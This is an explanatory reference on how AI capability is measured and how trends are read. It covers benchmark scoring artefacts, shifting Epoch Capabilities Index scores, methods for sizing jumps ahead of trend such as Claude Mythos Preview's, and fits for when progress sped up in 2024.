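Many benchmarks give no credit for a partly correct answer. In a hypothetical benchmark, each problem has ten steps, a model has to get every step right, and mistakes are independent of each other. Each new release improves per-step accuracy by 10 percentage points.

| Release | Accuracy on one step | Problems solved | Log-odds of solving a problem |
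|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | −5.1 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | −3.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | −2.1 |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | −0.6 |

The share of problems solved is the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power. It stays near zero for three releases and then rises steeply, although the underlying skill improved at a constant rate. The leap at release 5 therefore has no cause specific to that release.

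In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of measure can make "emergent" abilities seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Many of the sudden rises became smooth when they scored the same answers with a measure that gives partial credit. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their prediction error in training fell below a threshold, even with smooth measures. Later work by Schaeffer's group, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that the choice of measure also affects how well researchers can predict benchmark scores.

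The last column of the table shows why fitting a sigmoid helps. A sigmoid converts log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, into a score. The log-odds rise by 1.4 to 1.8 with each release, so most of the apparent take-off disappears. But only scores above zero can be converted back to log-odds. On a test of 200 problems, release 1 would solve none in most runs and release 2 only about one, so the test would provide almost no information about early progress.

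Partial credit is not always the better measure. If a program is useless unless every part of it works, the jump from 11% to 35% is a real improvement for someone who needs the program. In that case, we can use the date of the jump to mark when the model became useful for that job, and partial credit, which changes more smoothly, to trace the causes.

### Why the same model gets a new score

Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September 2026 and 169 in November. At 14 points a year, the 3-point difference equals 2.6 months of progress. Because both scores are rounded, the true figure could be from 1.7 to 3.4 months.

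Other models' scores have also risen slightly. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 points in April 2026, with a 90% interval from 155 to 161. In June, ProPakistani reported 160 for the same model and 161 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's September table lists them at 161.7 and 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro therefore gained nearly three points in five months and ended just above its original interval, while Fable 5's lead over it hardly changed.

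Some movement in the scores is normal, because Epoch AI estimates them all together. The set of benchmarks has also grown from the 41 that Epoch AI's *Overview* counted in June 2026 to 59. Changes of method can also move scores. Earlier in the year, AIgazine reported that the index had stopped scoring a model's different settings separately and now used the model's best result across all of them.

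It is unclear which of these raised Astra's score. Astra may have new results, for instance on a benchmark it had not been tested on before or at a higher effort setting. The scale may also have stretched. Suppose a new fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 16% closer together. Epoch AI still sets the distance between them to 20 points, so all the other distances grow. A model 16 points above GPT-5 moves to 19 points above it, which alone would take Astra from 166 to 169.

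Saved copies of the two tables would help distinguish these explanations. Stretching the scale moves every model in proportion to its distance from GPT-5, so it would have raised Claude Fable 5 from 162.5 to about 165. If the scores of Fable 5 and nearby models didn't change, the change probably came from Astra's own results.

The main precaution when comparing two scores is to take both from the same table. Subtracting GPT-5.5 Pro's April score from Astra's November score gives 10 points, but nearly three of those come from re-estimating GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

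Indexes that simply average a set of tests, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, have a worse version of this problem. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53, although Claude Fable 5 had scored 64.9 in June. The index had presumably changed again since its July revision. Astra's 12-point deficit against Fable 5's June score is therefore not meaningful, but its 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is, because both of those scores come from the same version of the index.

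### Are equal steps on the scale equal steps in ability?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argues that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability has this property. If Lewis is right, claims about the speed of progress depend partly on the choice of scale.

The sigmoid makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Those values follow from the choice of curve, not from the benchmark results, much as the spacing of IQ scores follows from the decision to fit them to a bell curve.

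Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data as well as the sigmoid did, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. But the choice of curve affects how improvements compare. Going from 73% to 96% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 73% on the straight line, and about twice as large on the sigmoid.

The method also assumes that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and slope. Lewis considers this doubtful, because real curves are only roughly S-shaped and deviate from an S in different ways. Without the assumption, the data still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

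People also design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. Many tests introduced since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. Adding these tests shifts the measure of "general capability" towards the strengths of the newest models, which could make steady progress look faster.

METR's tasks may have a similar seam between the short software actions and the longer tasks. Lewis uses it to explain why Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by about 25%, rather than rises, if one edits the data so that the model passes all the short tasks it failed. Those failures made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

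Time horizons have a natural unit, the minute, but Lewis doubts that minutes measure ability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. In minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, a few months' progress at recent rates. The minutes also depend on who does the task. On work taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the outsiders it hired.

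Epoch AI partly concedes the point, saying that its index may be linear while other things people care about are not linear in ECI points. The paper's results were also stable when benchmarks were dropped, which is reassuring but doesn't address the objection about the sigmoid, because all 100 refits used the same curve. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve mostly affects the details. Replacing each ECI score with the model's rank gives a chart of much the same shape, with a correlation of about 0.97.

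The history of temperature offers some hope for a better scale. Early thermometers disagreed about the size of a degree because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. Better theory and better instruments together produced a scale that didn't depend on the liquid, but AI has no comparable theory yet.

The objection is strongest against comparisons between distant parts of the scale, such as a claim that progress was twice as fast from 2024 to 2026 as from 2022 to 2024. Redrawing the scale could shrink one period and stretch the other. The objection is just as strong against a claim that one jump was twice as large as another several years earlier, and against forecasts that extend a straight line far beyond current models.

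### Dates that depend only on the ranking

Even if we trust only the order of the models, we can say when a model set a record and how long the record stood. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and in Epoch AI's September 2026 table no model beats it until Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, 352 days later. Stretching the scale can't change that number because it leaves the models in the same order.

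The lag between two developers is also unaffected, because calculating it uses the scores only to decide which model is better. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3. The frontier first passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so Moonshot was 133 days behind.

Converting a small gap into months is also fairly safe if the gap and the pace come from the same part of the scale. If a redrawn scale doubled all the distances around 160 points, a three-point gap would become six points and the pace would rise from 14 points a year to 28, so the gap would still equal 2.6 months. The conversion is slightly riskier for GPT-6 Astra, because Epoch AI estimated the 14-point pace from models that scored no higher than 162.5, and Astra scored higher.

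But the ranking can be wrong. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and their 90% intervals overlap almost completely, so GPT-4's record may have ended later than the table shows. Kimi K3's interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier passed the lower figure in December 2025 and the upper one in April 2026, so Moonshot is between three and seven months behind, before allowing for errors in the frontier models' scores.

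## Measuring how far a single model jumped ahead of the trend

It is more useful to know how many months ahead of the old trend a model reached its score than how many points it leads by. A lead of seven points means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a simple way to calculate the lead in months. The research group used it between 2015 and 2019 to look for abrupt progress in the history of technology.

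### The calculation and its rules

The analyst works out the average rate of progress before the new result, divides the new gain by that rate, and subtracts the time that has passed since the previous record:

lead = (new score − previous record) / past rate − time elapsed

Suppose the previous record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the measure had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend.

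Because of the subtraction, a long pause followed by a catch-up doesn't count as a jump. If nothing improved for a century and someone then made exactly a century's worth of progress at once, the lead would be zero.

The past rate is the hard part. AI Impacts takes the average between the first and last points of a chosen period instead of fitting a line through all of them. Its researchers chose the period by judgement, but they generally followed these rules:

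- Measure a lead only if there are at least two earlier data points, and skip it if important earlier data is probably missing.
- Assume that progress is linear or exponential unless the data clearly follows some other curve. If it is unclear which of the two fits, lean towards exponential.
- Don't assume a faster trend after one leap. After two in a row, start a new trend.
- Record only what is certain. If a value was somewhere between 10 and 12, enter 10. If an advance happened at some time between 2010 and 2015, enter it in 2015.

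The estimated size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve assumed for the trend. If ships were growing exponentially, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time. But British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along an even steeper curve, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

AI Impacts calls a lead of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It adds the label "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. A large lead may not be robust. If the earlier points are few or scattered, many different lines fit them, so it is not very surprising when the next point misses the best-fitting line.

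### Abrupt progress in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had a lead of ten years or more, and 15 had a lead of a hundred years or more. The researchers counted 88 substantial leads but judged only 20 of them robust.

Ten events produced large, robust leads over the trend. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

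The researchers looked for cases that seemed abrupt, so these figures don't show how often technology in general jumps ahead of the trend. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

Two of the cases come from AI, and neither had a ten-year lead over the trend. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

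Some leaps marked the start of faster progress. In 1987 a new material set a record temperature for superconductivity that was 140 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The size of the leap alone would not have shown that the pace had changed.

### How far ahead was o1-mini?

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, is a good test case. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists it with a score of 136.64 and a release date of 12 September 2024. The previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, from 20 June. The gain was 6.64 points in 84 days, or 0.23 years.

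The simplest way to estimate the past rate is to compare GPT-4, which scored 126.19 in March 2023, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 3.81 points higher 1.27 years later. That is 3.0 points a year. At that rate, 6.64 points would take 2.2 years, and subtracting 0.23 years leaves a lead of about 2.0 years.

Other past rates are just as defensible. The table shows the lead under four of them, calculated first from o1-mini's central score and then from 132.97, the lower end of its 90% interval.

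| Past rate (points a year) | Period it comes from | Lead at 136.64 | Lead at 132.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 6 | Non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |
| 8.3 | Epoch AI's older series, which starts in December 2021 | 0.6 years | 0.1 years |
| 11.4 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 years | 0.0 years |

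The rate of 3.0 is low because the period starts at GPT-4, whose record stood for almost a year.

The 6-point rate is Epoch AI's fit, but it includes models that came out after o1-mini, so nobody could have used it in September 2024. The 8.3-point rate comes from an earlier version of the index, so it is only roughly comparable.

The AI Impacts rules arguably favour the fastest rate. After Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, three records in a row showed gains of 10 to 13 points a year, which is enough to start a new trend. But that trend covers only 16 weeks. If we replace Claude 3 Opus's score with either end of its interval, the rate could be anything from 4 to 26 points a year.

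So o1-mini was ahead of the trend, but the evidence at the time could not show whether by a few months or two years. The estimate depends even more on the choice of past rate of improvement than on the uncertainty in o1-mini's score.

We can use a prediction interval instead of the researcher's judgement to decide whether the lead was robust. This is the range in which the next record should fall if the old trend continues, allowing for uncertainty in the scores and the usual scatter around the trend line. Epoch AI's 90% interval for non-reasoning models in mid-September 2024 runs from about 127 to 138, and o1-mini's score was inside it.

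The next model to set a record, o1, scored 142.7 in December 2024, above the interval's upper limit of 139.2 for that date. Non-reasoning models released around the same time were still close to the old trend line. Together, these results make it unlikely that o1-mini's high score was a fluke.

You can also measure the lead from the prediction line. On 12 September o1-mini was 4.0 points above the line, a lead of about 0.6 years at the line's slope. The AI Impacts formula gives 0.9 years at nearly the same rate, mainly because it starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about a point below the line. Measuring from the line avoids counting a weak previous record's shortfall as part of the new model's lead, as the formula does.

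### Why ten years is the wrong threshold for AI

A ten-year threshold would miss every advance that people in the field argue about. At 3.0 points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to be ten years ahead, and no public model reached that until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a ten-year lead would be 140 points, but the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the September 2026 table is 108.

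AI Impacts chose thresholds of ten and a hundred years for trends that often run for decades or centuries. The current ECI starts in 2023, so a ten-year lead would be almost three times as long as the whole record.

A threshold based on scatter suits the field better. On 9 June 2026, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 161.95, and the upper end of its 90% interval was 166.90. To fall outside the interval, a new record would have to be about five points above the line, or four months ahead of it. Claude Fable 5, released that day with a score of 162.48, was about two weeks ahead, well within the normal scatter.

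### Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the index, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AECI uses the same kind of equation as Epoch AI's index but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few tests link the two sets of scores, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with those on the public index.

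To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the best setting of each Claude model and dropped any model that didn't set a new company record. It then chose one model as a break point, fitted one line up to it and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this for each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The ratios differ so much because Mythos Preview was the only model after Opus 4.6, so its score and date largely determined the slope after that break.

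Anthropic published a more useful measurement in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. It fitted a single line through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 only 1.0. Dividing these gaps by the slope puts Mythos Preview five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead.

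A single step of 5.8 points can produce very different slope ratios. Suppose that Claude models had been improving by exactly 13.6 points a year before the step:

| Start of the later period | Apparent pace after the step | Ratio to the old pace | Lead over the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, two months earlier | 48 points a year | 3.6 | 5 months |
| Opus 4.5, four and a half months earlier | 29 points a year | 2.2 | 5 months |
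| A model one year earlier | 19 points a year | 1.4 | 5 months |

Spreading the same 5.8 points over a longer period lowers the ratio but doesn't change the lead, so the lead is the better number to report for a single surprising model. One jump could produce a ratio of about 4.28 even if the pace of research never changed again, so a ratio that size doesn't show that research is going four times as fast.

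The size of the lead is uncertain. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's best version a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the same margins apply to the 5.8 points, the lead is roughly three to nine months.

Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals show how much the result depends on individual benchmarks, but not whether the benchmarks as a whole favour Claude. Anthropic called the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and it had few that were hard enough to measure a model this strong.

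It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This checks whether the newest model always looks like a break in the trend until later results arrive.

### Did outside measurements agree?

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

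We can apply the AI Impacts formula by counting doublings instead of points. Going from 12 to 16 hours is 0.4 doublings, which takes about 82 days at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. Subtracting the 61 days between the models puts the newer one three weeks ahead of the trend. The ends of the interval give results from five months behind the trend to a year ahead of it.

Todd had predicted a time horizon of about 40 hours from Mythos Preview's AECI score, but noted that the longest task in METR's test takes a person 30 hours. METR's interval includes Todd's prediction, so the result is consistent with the jump but doesn't confirm it.

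Mythos Preview is missing from Epoch AI's table, but Todd reported an outside estimate of about 161 points on the public scale, which would put the model on the industry's trend. The estimate is a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent measurement.

The public table allows an indirect check because it includes Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview. In Epoch AI's data, nine Claude models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 each set a new Claude record. A straight line fitted through these nine rises 14.0 points a year, close to Anthropic's 13.6, and all nine lie within two points of it. The next table extends the line to later models.

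| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Claude line on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 155.8 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 157.4 | +0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 157.9 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 159.6 | +2.0 |

The pattern is much the same as on Anthropic's index. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 continued the old line, while Fable 5 was about four months ahead of it, more than twice as far from the line as any of the nine earlier models. Anthropic's private benchmarks therefore don't fully explain the jump. The jump's exact size is less certain because the lower end of Fable 5's interval is only 1.5 points above the line.

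But Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend for the whole industry. Earlier Claude models had been below that trend, Opus 4.5 by about four points and Opus 4.6 by about two. So Anthropic's new models were well above the company's own trend but roughly level with the industry's. Anyone who reports a jump has to say which trend they measured it from, because the two trends support different conclusions about how fast AI is improving.

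The jump may also have been larger in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. An index of general capability averages a gain like this with smaller gains in other skills.

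### Human research, a larger model or help from AI

Anthropic, which credited the gain to its human researchers, gave external reviewers more detail about their advances than it gave the public.

The company also gave several reasons to doubt that AI had sped up the research. Mythos Preview could not have contributed much to its own development, so any help would have come from earlier, weaker models. Employees first credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but these turned out to be smaller than they had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

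Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Todd thought the staff's estimate was too high and cited a figure of 1.6 times, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of two times for Opus 4.6, which was available earlier.

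The main rival explanation is a larger training run. Todd inferred from Mythos Preview's higher price that the model might be about five times larger. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi also attributed the jump to the model's extra size, citing as support that Opus 4.7 fell on the old trend line. On this view, the gap between the two models is roughly what Anthropic gained by moving to the larger one.

Both explanations could be true, since a research advance may have made a larger model worth training. We can't use Opus 4.7's score to distinguish them, because Anthropic might not have applied the new methods to that model.

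Opus 5 is more informative about the role of size. It costs much less than Fable 5, which suggests a smaller model, yet Anthropic found it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 on the AECI. It was also the first Opus model above the old trend. So size alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But Anthropic could have used a larger model to help train Opus 5, in which case Opus 5 would have benefited indirectly from that model's size. Outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model to say more.

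### Whether the lead lasted

Three later models reached or passed Mythos Preview's level on the AECI by September 2026. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, so scores in different rows below may not be comparable.

| System card | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 158.9 | 161.3 | – | – |
| July 2026 | – | 161.3 | 162.1 | – |
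| September 2026 | – | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |

In June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher, a pace of about 14 points a year and almost the same as before the jump. It stayed about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Mythos 5 would probably have fallen back towards that line if Mythos Preview's score had been a fluke. Anthropic argued that it should have moved further above the line if each model were speeding up work on the next. METR's own tests were also consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

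In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5, after about three months.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time event that raised the whole trend line without making later progress faster. This level shift reached Anthropic's two model families at different times. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed on the old line after Mythos Preview had risen above it, and the Opus models did not rise above it until Opus 5 in July.

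The evidence against a large, lasting acceleration is fairly good, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. If the pace had risen from 13.6 to 20 points a year in April, Anthropic's models would have been less than three points higher by September than at the old pace. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide. Some of that uncertainty affects all Claude models in the same way, so the differences between them are more reliable than the individual scores. But five months of releases are too few to rule out a modest change of pace.

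## Finding when the pace of progress changed

A few months of releases can show that a company's models improved, but it takes a longer record to show that the pace of improvement changed. The most closely studied case is 2024, when several measures of AI capability seem to have started rising almost twice as fast. The evidence for a speed-up around then is fairly good, but the month is much less certain. The month matters for working out the cause because the first reasoning models came out that September.

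### Two joined lines through 17 records

Epoch AI looked for the change in the older of its two ECI tables, which runs from December 2021 to December 2025. The method has five steps:

1. Keep only the 17 models that set a record, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.0 to Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0.
2. Choose 5,000 candidate dates for the break, all between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, so that each line has some models to fit.
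3. For each candidate date, fit two straight lines that meet there.
4. Keep the date with the smallest squared error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the scores and the lines.
5. Check whether two lines improve on one by enough to justify the extra complexity.

The formula for the joined lines is:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the time in years and τ is the candidate date. Before τ, the last term is zero and scores rise by b points a year. After τ, they rise by b + c points a year. The last term starts from zero at τ, so the two lines meet there.

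The best date for the change was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Applying the same method to METR's time horizons showed a smaller and later change, a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the last step has to penalize the extra parameters. Epoch AI used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which both combine the squared error (RSS) with a charge for each of the k parameters:

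AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, 17. Lower values are better.

| | Parameters | Squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The squared errors come from refitting the published scores, which reproduces Epoch AI's slopes. Adding the break reduces the squared error by 42%. The evidence favours two lines over one by 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC.

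Those ratios make the case look stronger than it is. AIC penalizes complicated models too little when there are few data points, and the usual correction for small samples lowers the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 4. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the frontier data, and two lines fit better than one in 90% of them by AIC and in about 80% by BIC.

Resampling also gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the break. The data therefore support a faster pace much more strongly than they support a break in April.

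### Why joined lines can put the break too early

The first reasoning models appeared on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date and more than three weeks after the end of the interval. This gap doesn't rule them out as the cause, because fitting joined lines tends to give the wrong date for a sudden rise in level.

Take the level shift from the invented example at the start of this reference. The pace is 2 points per release throughout, and the only change is an extra 8 points at release 7. The best joined lines look like this:

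| Release | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 46 | 48 | 50 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Joined lines | 46.0 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 64.1 | 67.9 |

The lines meet at release 4.6, about seven months before the step. Because they have to meet, the fit can reach the higher level only with a steep slope, which fits best if it starts early. That slope is 3.8 points per release, so an analyst would report that progress became 1.9 times as fast, even though the pace never changed.

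We can test how much this matters for the real scores by refitting them in other ways. In two of the fits, we also correct the date of the Gemini 1.5 Pro entry.

| Fit | Break | Pace before | Pace after | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined lines, as published | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| Joined lines, break forced to the first reasoning models | 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 159 |
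| Joined lines, Gemini corrected | 13 May 2024 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 141 |
| Separate lines, Gemini corrected, split at o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 7.9 | 13.5 | 128 |

Correcting one model moves the break by five weeks. Forcing the break to September makes the fit only 15% worse, compared with 71% worse for a single line. The separate lines in the last row, which have a step of 5.6 points between them, fit slightly better than the joined lines. But they use one more parameter, so the two are almost tied on AIC. The scores are compatible with either a gradual change in spring 2024 or a sudden step in September followed by a faster climb.

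The scores are also compatible with a pause. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the frontier rose by less than one point. If the split between two separate lines can fall anywhere, the best fit puts it at that gap, with a squared error of 86. The pace then barely rises, from 14.6 points a year before the gap to 16.5 after it. But the high early pace depends on models from the first 14 weeks of the series, whose scores are very uncertain. I would not put much weight on this fit, except as a warning that the "before" period is slow in large part because it includes the year in which nobody released anything much better than GPT-4.

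### Reasoning models and the ones that came before

For its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI sorted the models by type instead of continuing to search for a date. It fitted one line to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When o1-mini came out, the second line was about 4.7 points above the first, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace.

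Epoch AI uses a crude sorting rule that counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, whether or not it is one. This does little harm because only record-setting models affect the lines.

GPT-4 matters more, because without it a line through the other nine non-reasoning models rises by about 11 points a year. Most of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year comes from this one early model and the long gap after it. Non-reasoning models were already improving at close to the later pace in the spring and summer of 2024, before anyone outside the companies could use a reasoning model.

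This fits the finding by Ho and colleagues that extending the capability trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. So reasoning models probably raised the level of capability in late 2024 and kept the frontier advancing quickly, but part of the speed-up seems to have begun without them.

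### Eight curves on four measures

A break is only one way to describe faster progress. Scores might also have accelerated smoothly, a possibility that Epoch AI's first analysis did not test. For the report it published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves:

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
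| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the better BIC | The pace may change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The pace grows by a fixed percentage a year |
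| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at a finite date |

It fitted them to four measures: the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath; and a measure from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it reached the end of the data. The main measure was the average error over the next six months, a horizon Epoch AI chose before comparing the results. It repeated this with all four ways of preparing frontier data.

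Progress had clearly sped up on the three measures other than WeirdML. Across those three, the reasoning split did best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a pace two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several of the curves with a rising pace forecast about as well, and dropping one observation or a tenth of the daily values often changed which curve ranked first. The data aren't enough to distinguish a step in 2024 from a smooth acceleration that is still going on, which would lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

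The test also relies partly on hindsight. Epoch AI compiled its list of curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived in 2024. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for models that did not yet exist.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on tasks with such tight limits. That could explain why reasoning models brought no visible speed-up. But the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

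The three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

METR estimated time-horizon trends on nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, in a study summarized in its *Featured Research*. Time horizons on these benchmarks grew at rates broadly similar to METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months. This suggests that progress was also fast outside programming, but not that it sped up in 2024.

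### Could the measures share an artefact?

Agreement among three measures is less convincing if they share a flaw. FrontierMath feeds into both the mathematics index and the ECI. Programming makes up most of METR's tasks and a good part of the ECI.

A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that none of these scales has equal steps. If going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks is harder for a model than going from four-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks, steady progress would look like a speed-up in time horizons. For instance, long tasks might not be much harder than medium ones for a model that has learned to notice and fix its own mistakes.

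In 2024, models reached about the level where one set of METR's tasks gives way to another and where the ECI's newer benchmarks, which favour reasoning models, start to affect the score. If both scales are stretched at that level, both would show a speed-up at the same time, even if progress had been steady. The close correlation between the two scales can't rule that out.

Stretching the ECI scale can't change the order of the models on it. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, outscored GPT-4.5, which came out ten weeks later and was the best non-reasoning model on the ECI. So reasoning models did move ahead of the others on these tests, although the tests may favour them. The claim that the frontier then climbed twice as fast could fail if the scale were stretched, because it depends on comparing 10 points in 2023 with 10 points in 2025.

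Results from real work are a useful check on the scale, although they go back only to 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Extending METR's type of curve through these figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. This calculation is rough, and researchers may give the agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

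In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the popular charts exaggerate both the length of task that AI can complete and how fast that length is growing. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes this to benchmarks selecting for clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real research is messier.

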